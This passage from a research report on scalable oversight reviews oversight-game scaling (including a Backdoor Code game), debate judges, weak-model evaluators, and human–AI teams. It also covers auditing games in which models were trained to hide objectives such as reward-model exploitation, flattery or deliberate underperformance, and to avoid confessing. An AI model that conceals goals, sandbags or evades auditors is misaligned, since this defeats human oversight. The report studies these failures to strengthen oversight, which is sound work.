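Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to a model's general ability. They expected skill at any game, plotted against general ability, to follow a line with two bends. Below some level of ability, a model can't play properly, and small improvements in ability don't raise its skill. Above that level, skill rises steadily until the model has mastered the game, then levels off. They found this pattern in a simple counting game, where models did no better once they had discovered the winning strategy.

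On the rising part of the line, their model can be rearranged to show how the size of the gap affects the overseer:

opponent's advantage = c + (h − g)·x + h·gap

Here *x* is the overseer's general ability and *c* is a constant. The slope *g* is the number of points of game skill an overseer gains from each extra point of general ability, and *h* is the same slope for an opponent.

If AI models do the overseeing, *x* can increase with each generation, so a high *g* helps. Human ability stays roughly constant, so for people working without AI help, the effect of a stronger opponent depends on *h* alone. Stronger opponents gained little in Debate and Wargames, where *h* was close to zero, but *h* was clearly positive in Mafia and Backdoor Code.

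A positive slope doesn't necessarily mean that stronger models deceive better. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked. Their working flaws were no more likely to escape detection than those of weaker models. The slope might therefore change once models can reliably write working flaws, and extrapolations have to allow for that.

Engels and colleagues used their results to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. For an opponent 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game, they estimated success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor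 Code and 9.4% for Wargames.

*Scaling Laws* found that debate had the highest success rate of the four games, but this is not good evidence that debate would control a much stronger system. A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, and debate's estimated success rate is less than two percentage points above that. Someone who plays the other games at random almost never wins. The finding is still often read as favourable to debate, for example in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

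All four figures are predictions. Engels and colleagues tested single steps of oversight, not a whole chain, and calculated the rest by assuming that the fitted lines stay straight. Their own theory implies that the lines will bend somewhere. The estimates are too optimistic if overseers stop improving before their opponents do, and too pessimistic if opponents stop first.

The measure of general ability, another weakness, comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. These voters are evaluators in the sense used in this report. If they could no longer tell which answers were better, their votes would no longer measure the gap accurately, even though the games had no human participants. Engels and colleagues already suspect that some irregularities in their data reflect people's preferences rather than the models' intelligence.

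### Weak models in place of people

The main reason to use weak models as judges is that studying the gap takes a lot of data, and an experiment with human judges at ten gap sizes would be expensive. Researchers can choose from models with a wide range of abilities, and each can judge thousands of debates without fatigue or any memory of the previous one. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models.

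Some findings also agree across people and models. Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy for both. Liu's experiment used only altered debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. These debates also swayed people, which suggests that people and models share some weaknesses. But the experiment had no comparison group of debates that had failed this screening, so its results don't show how well the AI judges predicted people's reactions.

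The main objection, which Burns and colleagues raised about their own experiments, is that weak models may make different mistakes from people. Khan's debate experiments include several examples. People were less confident than their accuracy justified, while AI judges were overconfident. AI judges preferred longer arguments even when these were no better, and the weaker ones often changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. GPT-3.5-Turbo also became less accurate when debates continued beyond two rounds. A trend that depends on any of these tendencies may not apply to people.

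Carro and colleagues made the comparison directly, using debates about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one. Participants chose between the statements, read the debate and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the topic in general.

Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant improvement, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a consultant. The improvement may not mean that people learned from the debate. If it had merely made them doubt their first answer and guess, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%, and the debate percentages imply about 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. When Carro and colleagues included people who read a debate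 before discussing it in a group, accuracy after the debate was 61.3%, which is better evidence of learning.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but this change was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefits for people may not extend to weaker AI judges.

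The experiment is good reason not to treat one weak model as representative of people, or even of other models. It doesn't establish how people and models differ when the capability gap is the same, because the AI judges, though weaker than the debaters, knew much more about these topics than the human participants did. A judge who starts at 85% has little room to improve after a debate and more room to get worse.

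Carro and colleagues tried to make the models' starting points more similar by instructing them to hold true or false beliefs. This lowered average accuracy before the debate to about 50%. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose by about ten points, while Claude Sonnet 4's barely changed. When told to hold a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right answer 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. It may have been following its instructions, which is different from a person failing to change her mind.

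Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls for experiments that use both people and models to simulate the future capability gap. Models could judge debates at many gap sizes, while people judged the same debates at a few of them. Researchers could fit a trend to the results at smaller gaps, then publish a prediction of human accuracy at the largest gap they can test before recruiting the judges for it. If the prediction failed, they would have little reason to trust the trend at even larger gaps. Even if it succeeded, they would still need an explanation for why the trend should continue, such as evidence that honest debaters can reliably find the mistakes in long arguments. They could also run the test only on questions with known answers.

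## Where correct answers come from when no expert has them

In sandwiching, experts supply the answer key, but ground truth can also come from other sources, so the method may still work once a model surpasses those experts. For example, someone who has hidden a mistake in a document knows where it is, even if she understands little of the rest.

Each of the other sources covers only some questions, so its value depends on how closely those questions resemble the ones nobody can check.

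### Planted errors and hidden goals

Suppose the hospital's chatbot has become more accurate than the specialists. The hospital can still take 20 of its answers, multiply the dose in each by ten, and count how many of the altered answers the nurses flag. The altered doses are almost certainly wrong, even if nobody can vouch for the original ones. This measures how often the nurses catch errors of that kind, but not how often they raise false alarms, because a nurse who flags an unaltered answer may have found a real mistake.

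Auditing games apply the same idea to a model's goals. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other people try to find out what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models used in RLHF and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it queries. Because only one team lacked that access, the game can't show how much the access mattered. But Sheshadri and colleagues mention another 2025 game in which querying alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

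Human auditing games are hard to repeat, since participants who have learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, examine 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways, by training a model on either conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or documents that described it, and then using one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The investigator succeeded if one of its ten guesses matched the planted behaviour.

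Averaged over its tools, the investigator's success rate was 51.3% against the easiest method of planting behaviours and 22.2% against the hardest, though the 14 behaviours were the same. The success rate in an auditing game therefore depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour, and nobody knows which method best imitates a goal that a model picks up by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find because narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of the model. They recommend testing auditors on models trained in many different ways.

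Suppose the nurses catch 14 of the 20 planted errors and also flag 7 unaltered answers that prove to be wrong when checked. If natural errors are as easy to notice as planted ones, the nurses caught about 70% of them, so the unaltered answers contained about 10 errors. If natural errors are half as easy to notice, there were about 20. The hospital can't tell from the planted errors which estimate is right.

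### Formal proof

In mathematics, an answer can be proved correct even if no one can follow the argument. A formal proof breaks the argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. Many mathematicians write such proofs in a programming language called Lean.

These checks can find mistakes that expert readers have missed. The startup Axiom Math recently formalized the classification of finite simple groups. The proof covers tens of thousands of pages, and no human had fully understood it. According to Quanta Magazine, the company reports finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers along the way. Formalization used to be slow and tedious, but AI systems now do much of it. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November the company said it could do the same in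 30 hours.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs, although Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading them, which has been difficult. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*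 (2026).

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. The company also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still counted three withdrawals on 29 November.

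The figure of 17 in 722 is not an error rate, because manuscripts that nobody has read closely are counted as having no errors. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs. Some of these also depend on others. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers relies on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release.

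It isn't even clear that outside reviewers found the sign error. Infobae credits experts with finding a significant error, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems.

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement matches the original problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the statements matched. The risk of a mismatch varies a lot between results. It is small for the result that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, because the formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function.

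The formal proof may also differ from the written one. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the paper with its Lean code and found that the code often imposed stricter conditions on the functions involved, so the computer had proved less than the paper claimed at those points. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led a study of this mismatch, still thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution. OpenAI has said its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is true, but the written argument for it remains unchecked.

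Even a faithful translation can leave people disagreeing about what a result means. OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. A blog post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, criticizes the physicists who reviewed this work for mainly checking that the Lean code agreed with the text. Its author also disputes others' claim that the result solves half of the prize problem, a disagreement that Lean cannot settle.

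These limits affect how researchers could use formal proof to test overseers. They could ask mathematicians whether each written proof is correct and then score the verdicts against Lean. But a mathematician who correctly rejected a flawed proof of a true theorem would be marked wrong, unless someone had checked that the written proof matches the formal one. Formal proofs also supply correct answers much more readily than wrong ones, because failing to formalize a claim doesn't show that it is false. To measure how many wrong answers the mathematicians accept, researchers would need claims that someone had formally disproved, proofs with planted errors, or the original versions of the manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or repaired. Those manuscripts contain natural mistakes, though the test would cover only the ones somebody had found.

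The 372 results are also a selective sample of the model's work. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The results with formal proofs are a further selection, perhaps of those easiest to formalize. Outside mathematics, most questions have no formal version. Nobody can express in Lean whether two drugs are safe to take together or whether a research programme is worth funding without assuming most of what is in dispute.

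### Outcomes that arrive later

Some questions that no expert can answer today will have a known answer next year. Researchers could ask participants which of an AI system's forecasts they trust, then score their responses once the outcomes are clear, so nobody involved has to know more than the system.

A common way to grade probability forecasts is the Brier score:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

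The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If a system gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the score is 0.3², or 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.7², or 0.49.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, since an event with a 70% chance will fail to happen 30% of the time. Suppose one system correctly gives a 70% chance to each event in a long series, while another gives 80%. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.21 and 0.22. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 660 independent events. They can get that many from questions about next month's prices or match results, but not from questions about the effects of a new constitution.

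Later outcomes also tend to show whether a system does well overall without showing where it went wrong. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out that anyone can see that a chess program has won, but people can't reliably identify its weak moves. An overseer who has to approve individual decisions gets little help from the final result.

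Some predictions can't be checked because acting on them prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened otherwise. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a prediction that a suspect will commit another crime. If the court keeps him in jail, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. Likewise, if the hospital's chatbot warns a patient against combining two drugs and she follows its advice, the hospital doesn't learn whether the combination would have harmed her. It therefore discovers the chatbot's mistaken reassurances much more often than its needless warnings. Randomly ignoring some of the advice would fix this, but no hospital could do that with warnings about dangerous drugs.

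Forecasts that resolve quickly may also be a poor guide to ones that take decades. Overseers who judge monthly forecasts can learn from each month's results which arguments to distrust, but they would get no such practice with forecasts about the next 30 years.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

A case can be too difficult for any one specialist but not for all of them together. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate a system's accuracy from such judgments.

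Suppose a diagnostic system chooses between four diseases, each from a different specialty. For every case, the hospital picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the patient has the disease in her field. If she says yes, the hospital has the full answer, and if she says no, it has ruled out one option.

Say the hospital collects 100 cases in which the specialist said no. In 8 of them, the system had chosen the disease that she ruled out, and in the other 92 it had chosen something else. With *K* options, and *q* as the share of cases in which the system avoided the ruled-out option, the estimate is:

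accuracy = (K − 1)·q − (K − 2)

This gives 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 0.76, so the system is right in an estimated 76% of cases. Each case has three wrong options, and because the hospital chose the specialist at random, she is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. When the system makes a mistake, it chooses the option she ruled out a third of the time, so eight such clashes imply about 24 mistakes.

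Ruling out one option provides less information than a full diagnosis, so the estimate is less precise. Its standard error in this example is about 8 percentage points, compared with 4 points for 100 full diagnoses. Yin and colleagues calculate that matching the precision of full diagnoses takes 1 + (K − 2) ÷ accuracy times as many cases, where K is the number of options. Here that is about 3.6 times as many, and it would be more with more options.

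The formula worked in Yin and colleagues' experiments, though its estimates were less precise, as expected. On questions from US medical licensing exams, 300 ruled-out options gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.67% for one model, which had scored 92.66% on the full set. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, the estimates from three runs had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, compared with 1.7 points for the same number of full answers. But the researchers produced the judgments from existing answer keys, without specialists. The experiments therefore confirm the arithmetic but don't show how reliably real specialists rule out options.

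The specialists' reliability matters more as the system improves. If they wrongly ruled out their own disease in 10% of the cases where it is the right diagnosis and made no other mistakes, about 3% of their "no" answers would be false. A perfect system would disagree with all of these, and since the formula counts each disagreement as three mistakes, the system would appear only 90% accurate. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that answers can be unreliable and refer to existing methods for noisy labels, but those methods require some knowledge of how often the specialists are wrong.

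The procedure is also limited to human knowledge. If the hospital asked all four specialists about every case, the one who said yes would reveal the diagnosis. The method lets the hospital evaluate a system that is better than any single expert, with far fewer questions than a full panel would need. It would not help with a disease that none of the specialists can recognize, and Yin and colleagues say it is hard to apply to open-ended problems that nobody can turn into a list of options. Debugging a large product might be suitable, since the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault lies there. Choosing a research strategy probably isn't, because there is no specialist for each option who can confidently reject it.

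### Contradictions between answers

People can sometimes tell that a system has made a mistake without knowing the correct answer. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, it contradicts itself, and at least one of the forecasts is wrong. Fluri and colleagues, who give this example, searched for such contradictions in chess, forecasting and legal decisions.

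Chess is a useful case because programs play it far better than any person. Leela Chess Zero rates a position on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect the game, so the rating should stay the same. When Fluri and colleagues tested this on 200,000 positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In another test, Black's estimated chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after the move Leela recommended. A beginner can see that something is wrong there, although no grandmaster could reliably rate the positions better than Leela.

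Stronger play made contradictions rarer but didn't eliminate them. When Leela searched eight times as many positions before each rating, the number of contradictions fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for contradictory ratings found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

The hospital could use the same method on its chatbot. It could ask about 100 pairs of drugs, first whether A is safe to take with B and later whether B is safe to take with A. If 6 pairs of answers disagree, exactly one answer in each is wrong, so at least 6 of the 200 answers are wrong. The other 94 pairs could all be right or all be wrong, so the check shows only that between 6 and 194 answers are wrong.

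Passing a consistency check therefore does not prove that a model's answers are correct or honest. Contradictions probably expose only the errors that a model makes inconsistently, and a model that is consistently mistaken or deceives competently may escape notice, as Recchia and colleagues suspected. If developers train a model to pass the checks, it might also learn to repeat its mistakes consistently.

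Still, contradictions can show that human verdicts have failed, even without an answer key. If the chatbot gives two conflicting answers about a pair of drugs, and a nurse sees them on different days and approves both, she has approved at least one wrong answer. The hospital could count how often this happens. The mistakes would also be the chatbot's own, which avoids the main weakness of planted errors.

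### What remains of premise 4

Even when a system is better than the best experts, something independent of human verdicts can sometimes reveal that those verdicts have failed, so premise 4 is false as a general claim. Beginners can see the contradictions in Leela's ratings, and a planted error remains an error however capable the system is.

The problem remains for some questions that have no formal statement, no outcome that arrives in time, and no panel of specialists who together know the answer. One example is whether the available evidence shows that a new AI agent is safe to deploy. The hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe are often similar. Researchers can plant errors in a safety assessment or look for contradictions in it, which would expose some bad overseers. But even if the overseers passed, the assessment could still contain an error that nobody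 had planted and that produced no contradiction. The researchers would then have to assume that error rates measured on checkable mistakes also apply to mistakes they can't check.

Researchers can test part of that assumption in fields with more than one source of correct answers. Mathematicians could review proofs that have not yet been formalized, with some mistakes planted in them. Formalization would later expose natural gaps, as it did in the papers on finite simple groups, and researchers could compare how often the reviewers had caught each kind. If catch rates for planted mistakes predicted those for natural ones in mathematics, and similar comparisons succeeded in forecasting and medicine, it would be more reasonable to rely on planted mistakes where no other source of correct answers exists. If the predictions failed even in mathematics, a good score on planted errors in a safety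 assessment would be very weak evidence that reviewers can catch natural ones.

Comparisons of this kind don't work for questions of value. Two patients may disagree about whether three more months of life are worth the pain of a treatment without either being mistaken. An overseer's error rate on such a question is undefined until someone decides what counts as an error.

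## Human–AI teams as the thing being tested

A hospital that asked nurses to check a superhuman chatbot would probably give them help, such as an AI assistant that looks up doses or offers its own verdict on each answer. When a person and an AI assistant reach a verdict together, researchers can score them as one unit, an overseer–AI team. The argument against human-subject studies is based on people's poor judgment, but a team might judge much better than its human member.

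The accuracy of a human–AI team depends on how people use the AI's help. They may notice when the assistant is wrong, or they may stop looking once it has given an answer. Testing the assistant alone can't show which they will do, however capable it is, so only studies with people can establish the team's accuracy. Kulveit and colleagues point out that tests of whether a model could help someone design a biological weapon are already, in essence, tests of a team, and that looking at the model alone would greatly underestimate the risk.

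Participants in these studies are overseers under test, so researchers still need known answers to score them.

### Opportunity and risk

Complementarity is the case in which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. Suppose the hospital's assistant judges the same 100 chatbot answers that the nurses judged, and neither sees the other's verdicts. The nurses are right about 86 of them, as before, and the assistant about 88:

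| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Nurses right** | 80 | 6 |
| **Nurses wrong** | 8 | 6 |

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give names to the two cells where only one side is right:

- the opportunity, Ω, is the share of items on which the person is right and the model is wrong (here 6%)
- the risk, R, is the share on which the model is right and the person is wrong (here 8%)

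A perfect selector would always pick the correct verdict when there is one, so it would be right about 80 + 6 + 8 = 94 answers. That is Ω more than the assistant and R more than the nurses. Its gain over the better of the two is therefore the smaller number:

gain = min(Ω, R)

Here the gain, Ω, is 6 points. The hospital could not have calculated it from the two accuracy figures alone; it needed verdicts from both the nurses and the assistant on the same items. With the same accuracy figures, Ω would have been 0 if the nurses had also been wrong about every answer that the assistant misjudged, and 12 if the two had never made the same mistake.

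The formula also shows that a model can be superhuman on a task and still benefit from human judgment, as long as it makes some mistakes that people don't.

Real teams fall short of the perfect selector because they don't know which verdict is correct. They can combine verdicts by a rule, such as using the nurses' verdict whenever the assistant is unsure. Or the nurses can see the assistant's output before they decide, which may change Ω.

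### The average result before 2023

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better alone.

According to MIT Sloan, where the research was done, human–AI combinations did best on tasks where people outperformed the AI and on tasks that involved creating content. Overseeing a superhuman system is neither kind of task.

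These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Shi and colleagues note that most research on complementarity has used weak models and stylized tasks, such as predicting reoffending or classifying images. The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same literature and finds that most studies overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions were right. Teams that received this feedback did somewhat better. AI explanations were associated with good team performance when participants also got feedback, and with poor performance when they didn't.

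A plausible reason is that an explanation makes an answer more convincing whether or not it is correct, and feedback teaches people when to distrust it. But the reanalysis compares studies that differed in other ways too, and it calls for experiments that vary feedback directly. Overseers of a superhuman system might get no such feedback.

### Which kinds of help cause over-reliance

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied how to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini are factually accurate, a task that human raters already find hard. The study's AI fact-checker divided each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, with the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence.

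The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people recruited through Prolific. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Although the fact-checker was more accurate than its human overseers overall, using their verdicts for those 280 sentences and its own for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was small because people's 10.8-point advantage applied to only 15% of the sentences.

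Jain and colleagues then tested whether people would do better on the uncertain sentences with help from the fact-checker. Nine groups each saw a different selection of its output, and a tenth worked unaided. The groups averaged about 72 people. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether help caused over-reliance, meaning that people accept an AI's answer when it is wrong, so they compared assisted and unassisted people on the sentences that the fact-checker had misjudged.

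| What people saw | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict, with or without confidence | Better | Worse |
| Two opposing sets of quotations, reasoning and verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

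The fact-checker's reasoning and verdict together helped most when they were right. People who saw them without the confidence score judged 86% of the sentences correctly in those cases, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. But they did so much worse than unaided people when the fact-checker was wrong that their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. People who saw the search results and quotations scored 79.3% when the fact-checker was right and 64.0% when it was wrong, compared with 71.3% and 61.5% for unaided people.

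Jain and colleagues conclude that an assistant should present evidence and leave the verdict to the person. The data support this, though less firmly than the table suggests. Some results listed as "no clear change" were declines, the clearest of which narrowly missed statistical significance. Only one of the nine kinds of help, showing quotations, significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023), and the best of nine results will usually look good partly by chance.

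In a larger follow-up that gave raters quotations, the combined accuracy of people and fact-checker was 91.3%, two points higher than with unaided people. But anyone who had taken part before could join, so these raters had more practice than the unaided raters in the comparison. In a later round, combined accuracy with practised, unaided raters was 90.3%. Practice could therefore explain much of the gain, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the number of ratings per sentence differed.

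By that round, individual unaided raters were right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the fact-checker's full output made them less accurate on the uncertain sentences. A measurement of a team can therefore go out of date even if the model never changes. Practice at the task may also affect people differently from the learning the reanalysis recommends, in which they find out when their assistant is wrong.

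### A larger test on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues extended this work to tasks closer to AI oversight. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deceptive messages from an AI assistant, deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and choosing the better of two chatbot replies. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict.

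Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items only the people were right (Ω), and on 15.5% only Sonnet was, so always picking the right answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. That is a large opportunity, but because many items were hard for both, it is smaller than it would be if their mistakes were independent. Ω would then have been 0.625 × 0.347, or 21.7%.

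People were still more useful partners for Sonnet than Gemini 3 Flash was. They corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was more accurate overall. Replacing human overseers with a better-scoring model may therefore make oversight worse, because a checker adds little if it repeats the first model's mistakes.

The researchers then tested two kinds of help. In one, raters saw Sonnet's three best answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

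| Model and help | People right overall | People right when the model was wrong | Ω | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no help | 62.5% | 36.7% | 12.7% | 78.0% |
| Sonnet, three answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 7.1% | 72.4% |
| Gemini, no help | 62.5% | 36.2% | 13.2% | 76.6% |
| Gemini, smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% | 8.0% | 71.4% |

(The last two columns for assisted people follow from the formulas and the published error rates.)

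Overall accuracy barely changed, because people with help agreed with the model more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. They also made over a third fewer useful corrections, which can't be seen in the overall figures. With Gemini's help, people were slightly more accurate than either Gemini or unaided people, which is complementarity by the usual definition. But a selector choosing between their verdicts and Gemini's would have had less to gain than with unaided people's verdicts.

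Seeing alternatives did not protect raters from Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its three was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% on the task of choosing between replies. They didn't know which answer was Sonnet's top one, so its rationales may have persuaded them. Gemini's smaller questions left people little to do. On questions about culture, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers.

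One item shows how an error can spread from models to human raters. A user had asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and one of two similar replies ended with a question about a film the user had watched. Three unaided raters preferred that reply, as the original user had. Both models labelled the mention of the film out of place, and all six raters who saw their reasoning chose the other reply. Neither the raters nor the models had access to the earlier conversation, so the criticism sounded reasonable even though it was wrong about what this user wanted.

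The comparison between assisted and unassisted people is observational, because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned raters at random. They also don't know which raters searched the web. On factual questions designed for web search, people who saw three answers that Sonnet had produced without searching scored 26 points lower in accuracy than unassisted people. The assisted raters may have relied on those answers instead of searching, but a difference between the groups could also have contributed.

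Small differences in procedure can also be mistaken for effects of assistance. An early analysis discarded 25.8% of unaided raters' answers on the cultural questions because of how they had typed them, but almost none from people using Gemini's form. These exclusions accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on that dataset until the researchers corrected the error. Outsiders can't check for similar problems because the individual ratings are not public. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they obtained no ethics review and had no explicit procedure for informed consent.

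Choosing between finished human and AI verdicts worked little better than assistance. The researchers tried several selection rules on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of human answers. Even the rule that performed best for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. Across all the test items, taking the answer from whichever group agreed more, the three raters or five samples from Sonnet, scored 67.9%. Sonnet alone scored 67.0%, and perfect selection would have scored 79.1%.

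### The opportunity at 95% accuracy

Shi and colleagues had to look for tasks on which models still failed. They reviewed more than 40 benchmarks and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%. They most often rejected benchmarks because models already did too well. On a test of finding hidden flaws in code, for example, accuracy was 95.8%. An opportunity of 12.7% is therefore typical of the tasks they kept, not of oversight in general.

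The effect of better models follows from the definition:

Ω = (1 − model accuracy) × human accuracy on the model's errors

| Model accuracy | Ω if people are right on 37% of its errors | Ω if people are right on 21% of its errors |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 13.0% | 7.4% |
| 80% | 7.4% | 4.2% |
| 95% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Ω will shrink faster than the table shows if better models eliminate obvious mistakes first, and more slowly if the remaining errors are strange ones any layperson would notice.

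Useful corrections also become harder to find. Unaided people were wrong on about 24% of the items that Sonnet got right. In the current data, for every item that only the people got right, there were 1.2 that only Sonnet got right. If the model were right 95% of the time and human error rates stayed the same, that number would be about 12. A selection rule would have to pick out the one good correction from about 12 bad ones, and the tested rules failed on a much easier version of the problem.

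Researchers also need more test items to measure people's accuracy on a model's errors as those errors become rarer. To estimate that accuracy to within about 5 points, they need about 1,000 items if the model is right 65% of the time, but about 7,200 if it is right 95% of the time.

A small Ω can still be valuable, because accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose the hospital's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month and 500 are wrong, including 10 that could kill someone. Nurses who catch 37% of the errors will catch 185. If those include 9 of the 10 potentially fatal ones, the nurses prevent most of the serious harm while raising accuracy by less than two points. If they mostly catch outdated phone numbers, accuracy rises by the same amount but patients benefit very little.

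There is some evidence that the AI errors people correct include dangerous ones. On clearly specified household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet refused only 2 that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted. Most adults know household dangers from experience, which may not be true of a flaw in a training program. On one deception task about insider trading, people instead mainly corrected Sonnet's false accusations, and Sonnet caught four deceptive messages that people had missed.

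The methods for combining verdicts did worst on the tasks where human corrections mattered most. Across the household-safety and deception tasks, several selection rules all missed the same 59% of the available human corrections, compared with 3 to 4% on the other datasets. In 39 unsafe household cases that people had judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so a rule based on confidence never selected the human verdict. Assistance also reduced people's accuracy on detailed unsafe plans, from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. If the purpose of human oversight is to catch a few dangerous errors, a study should report how many of those errors people catch.

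### If an AI could predict the human verdict

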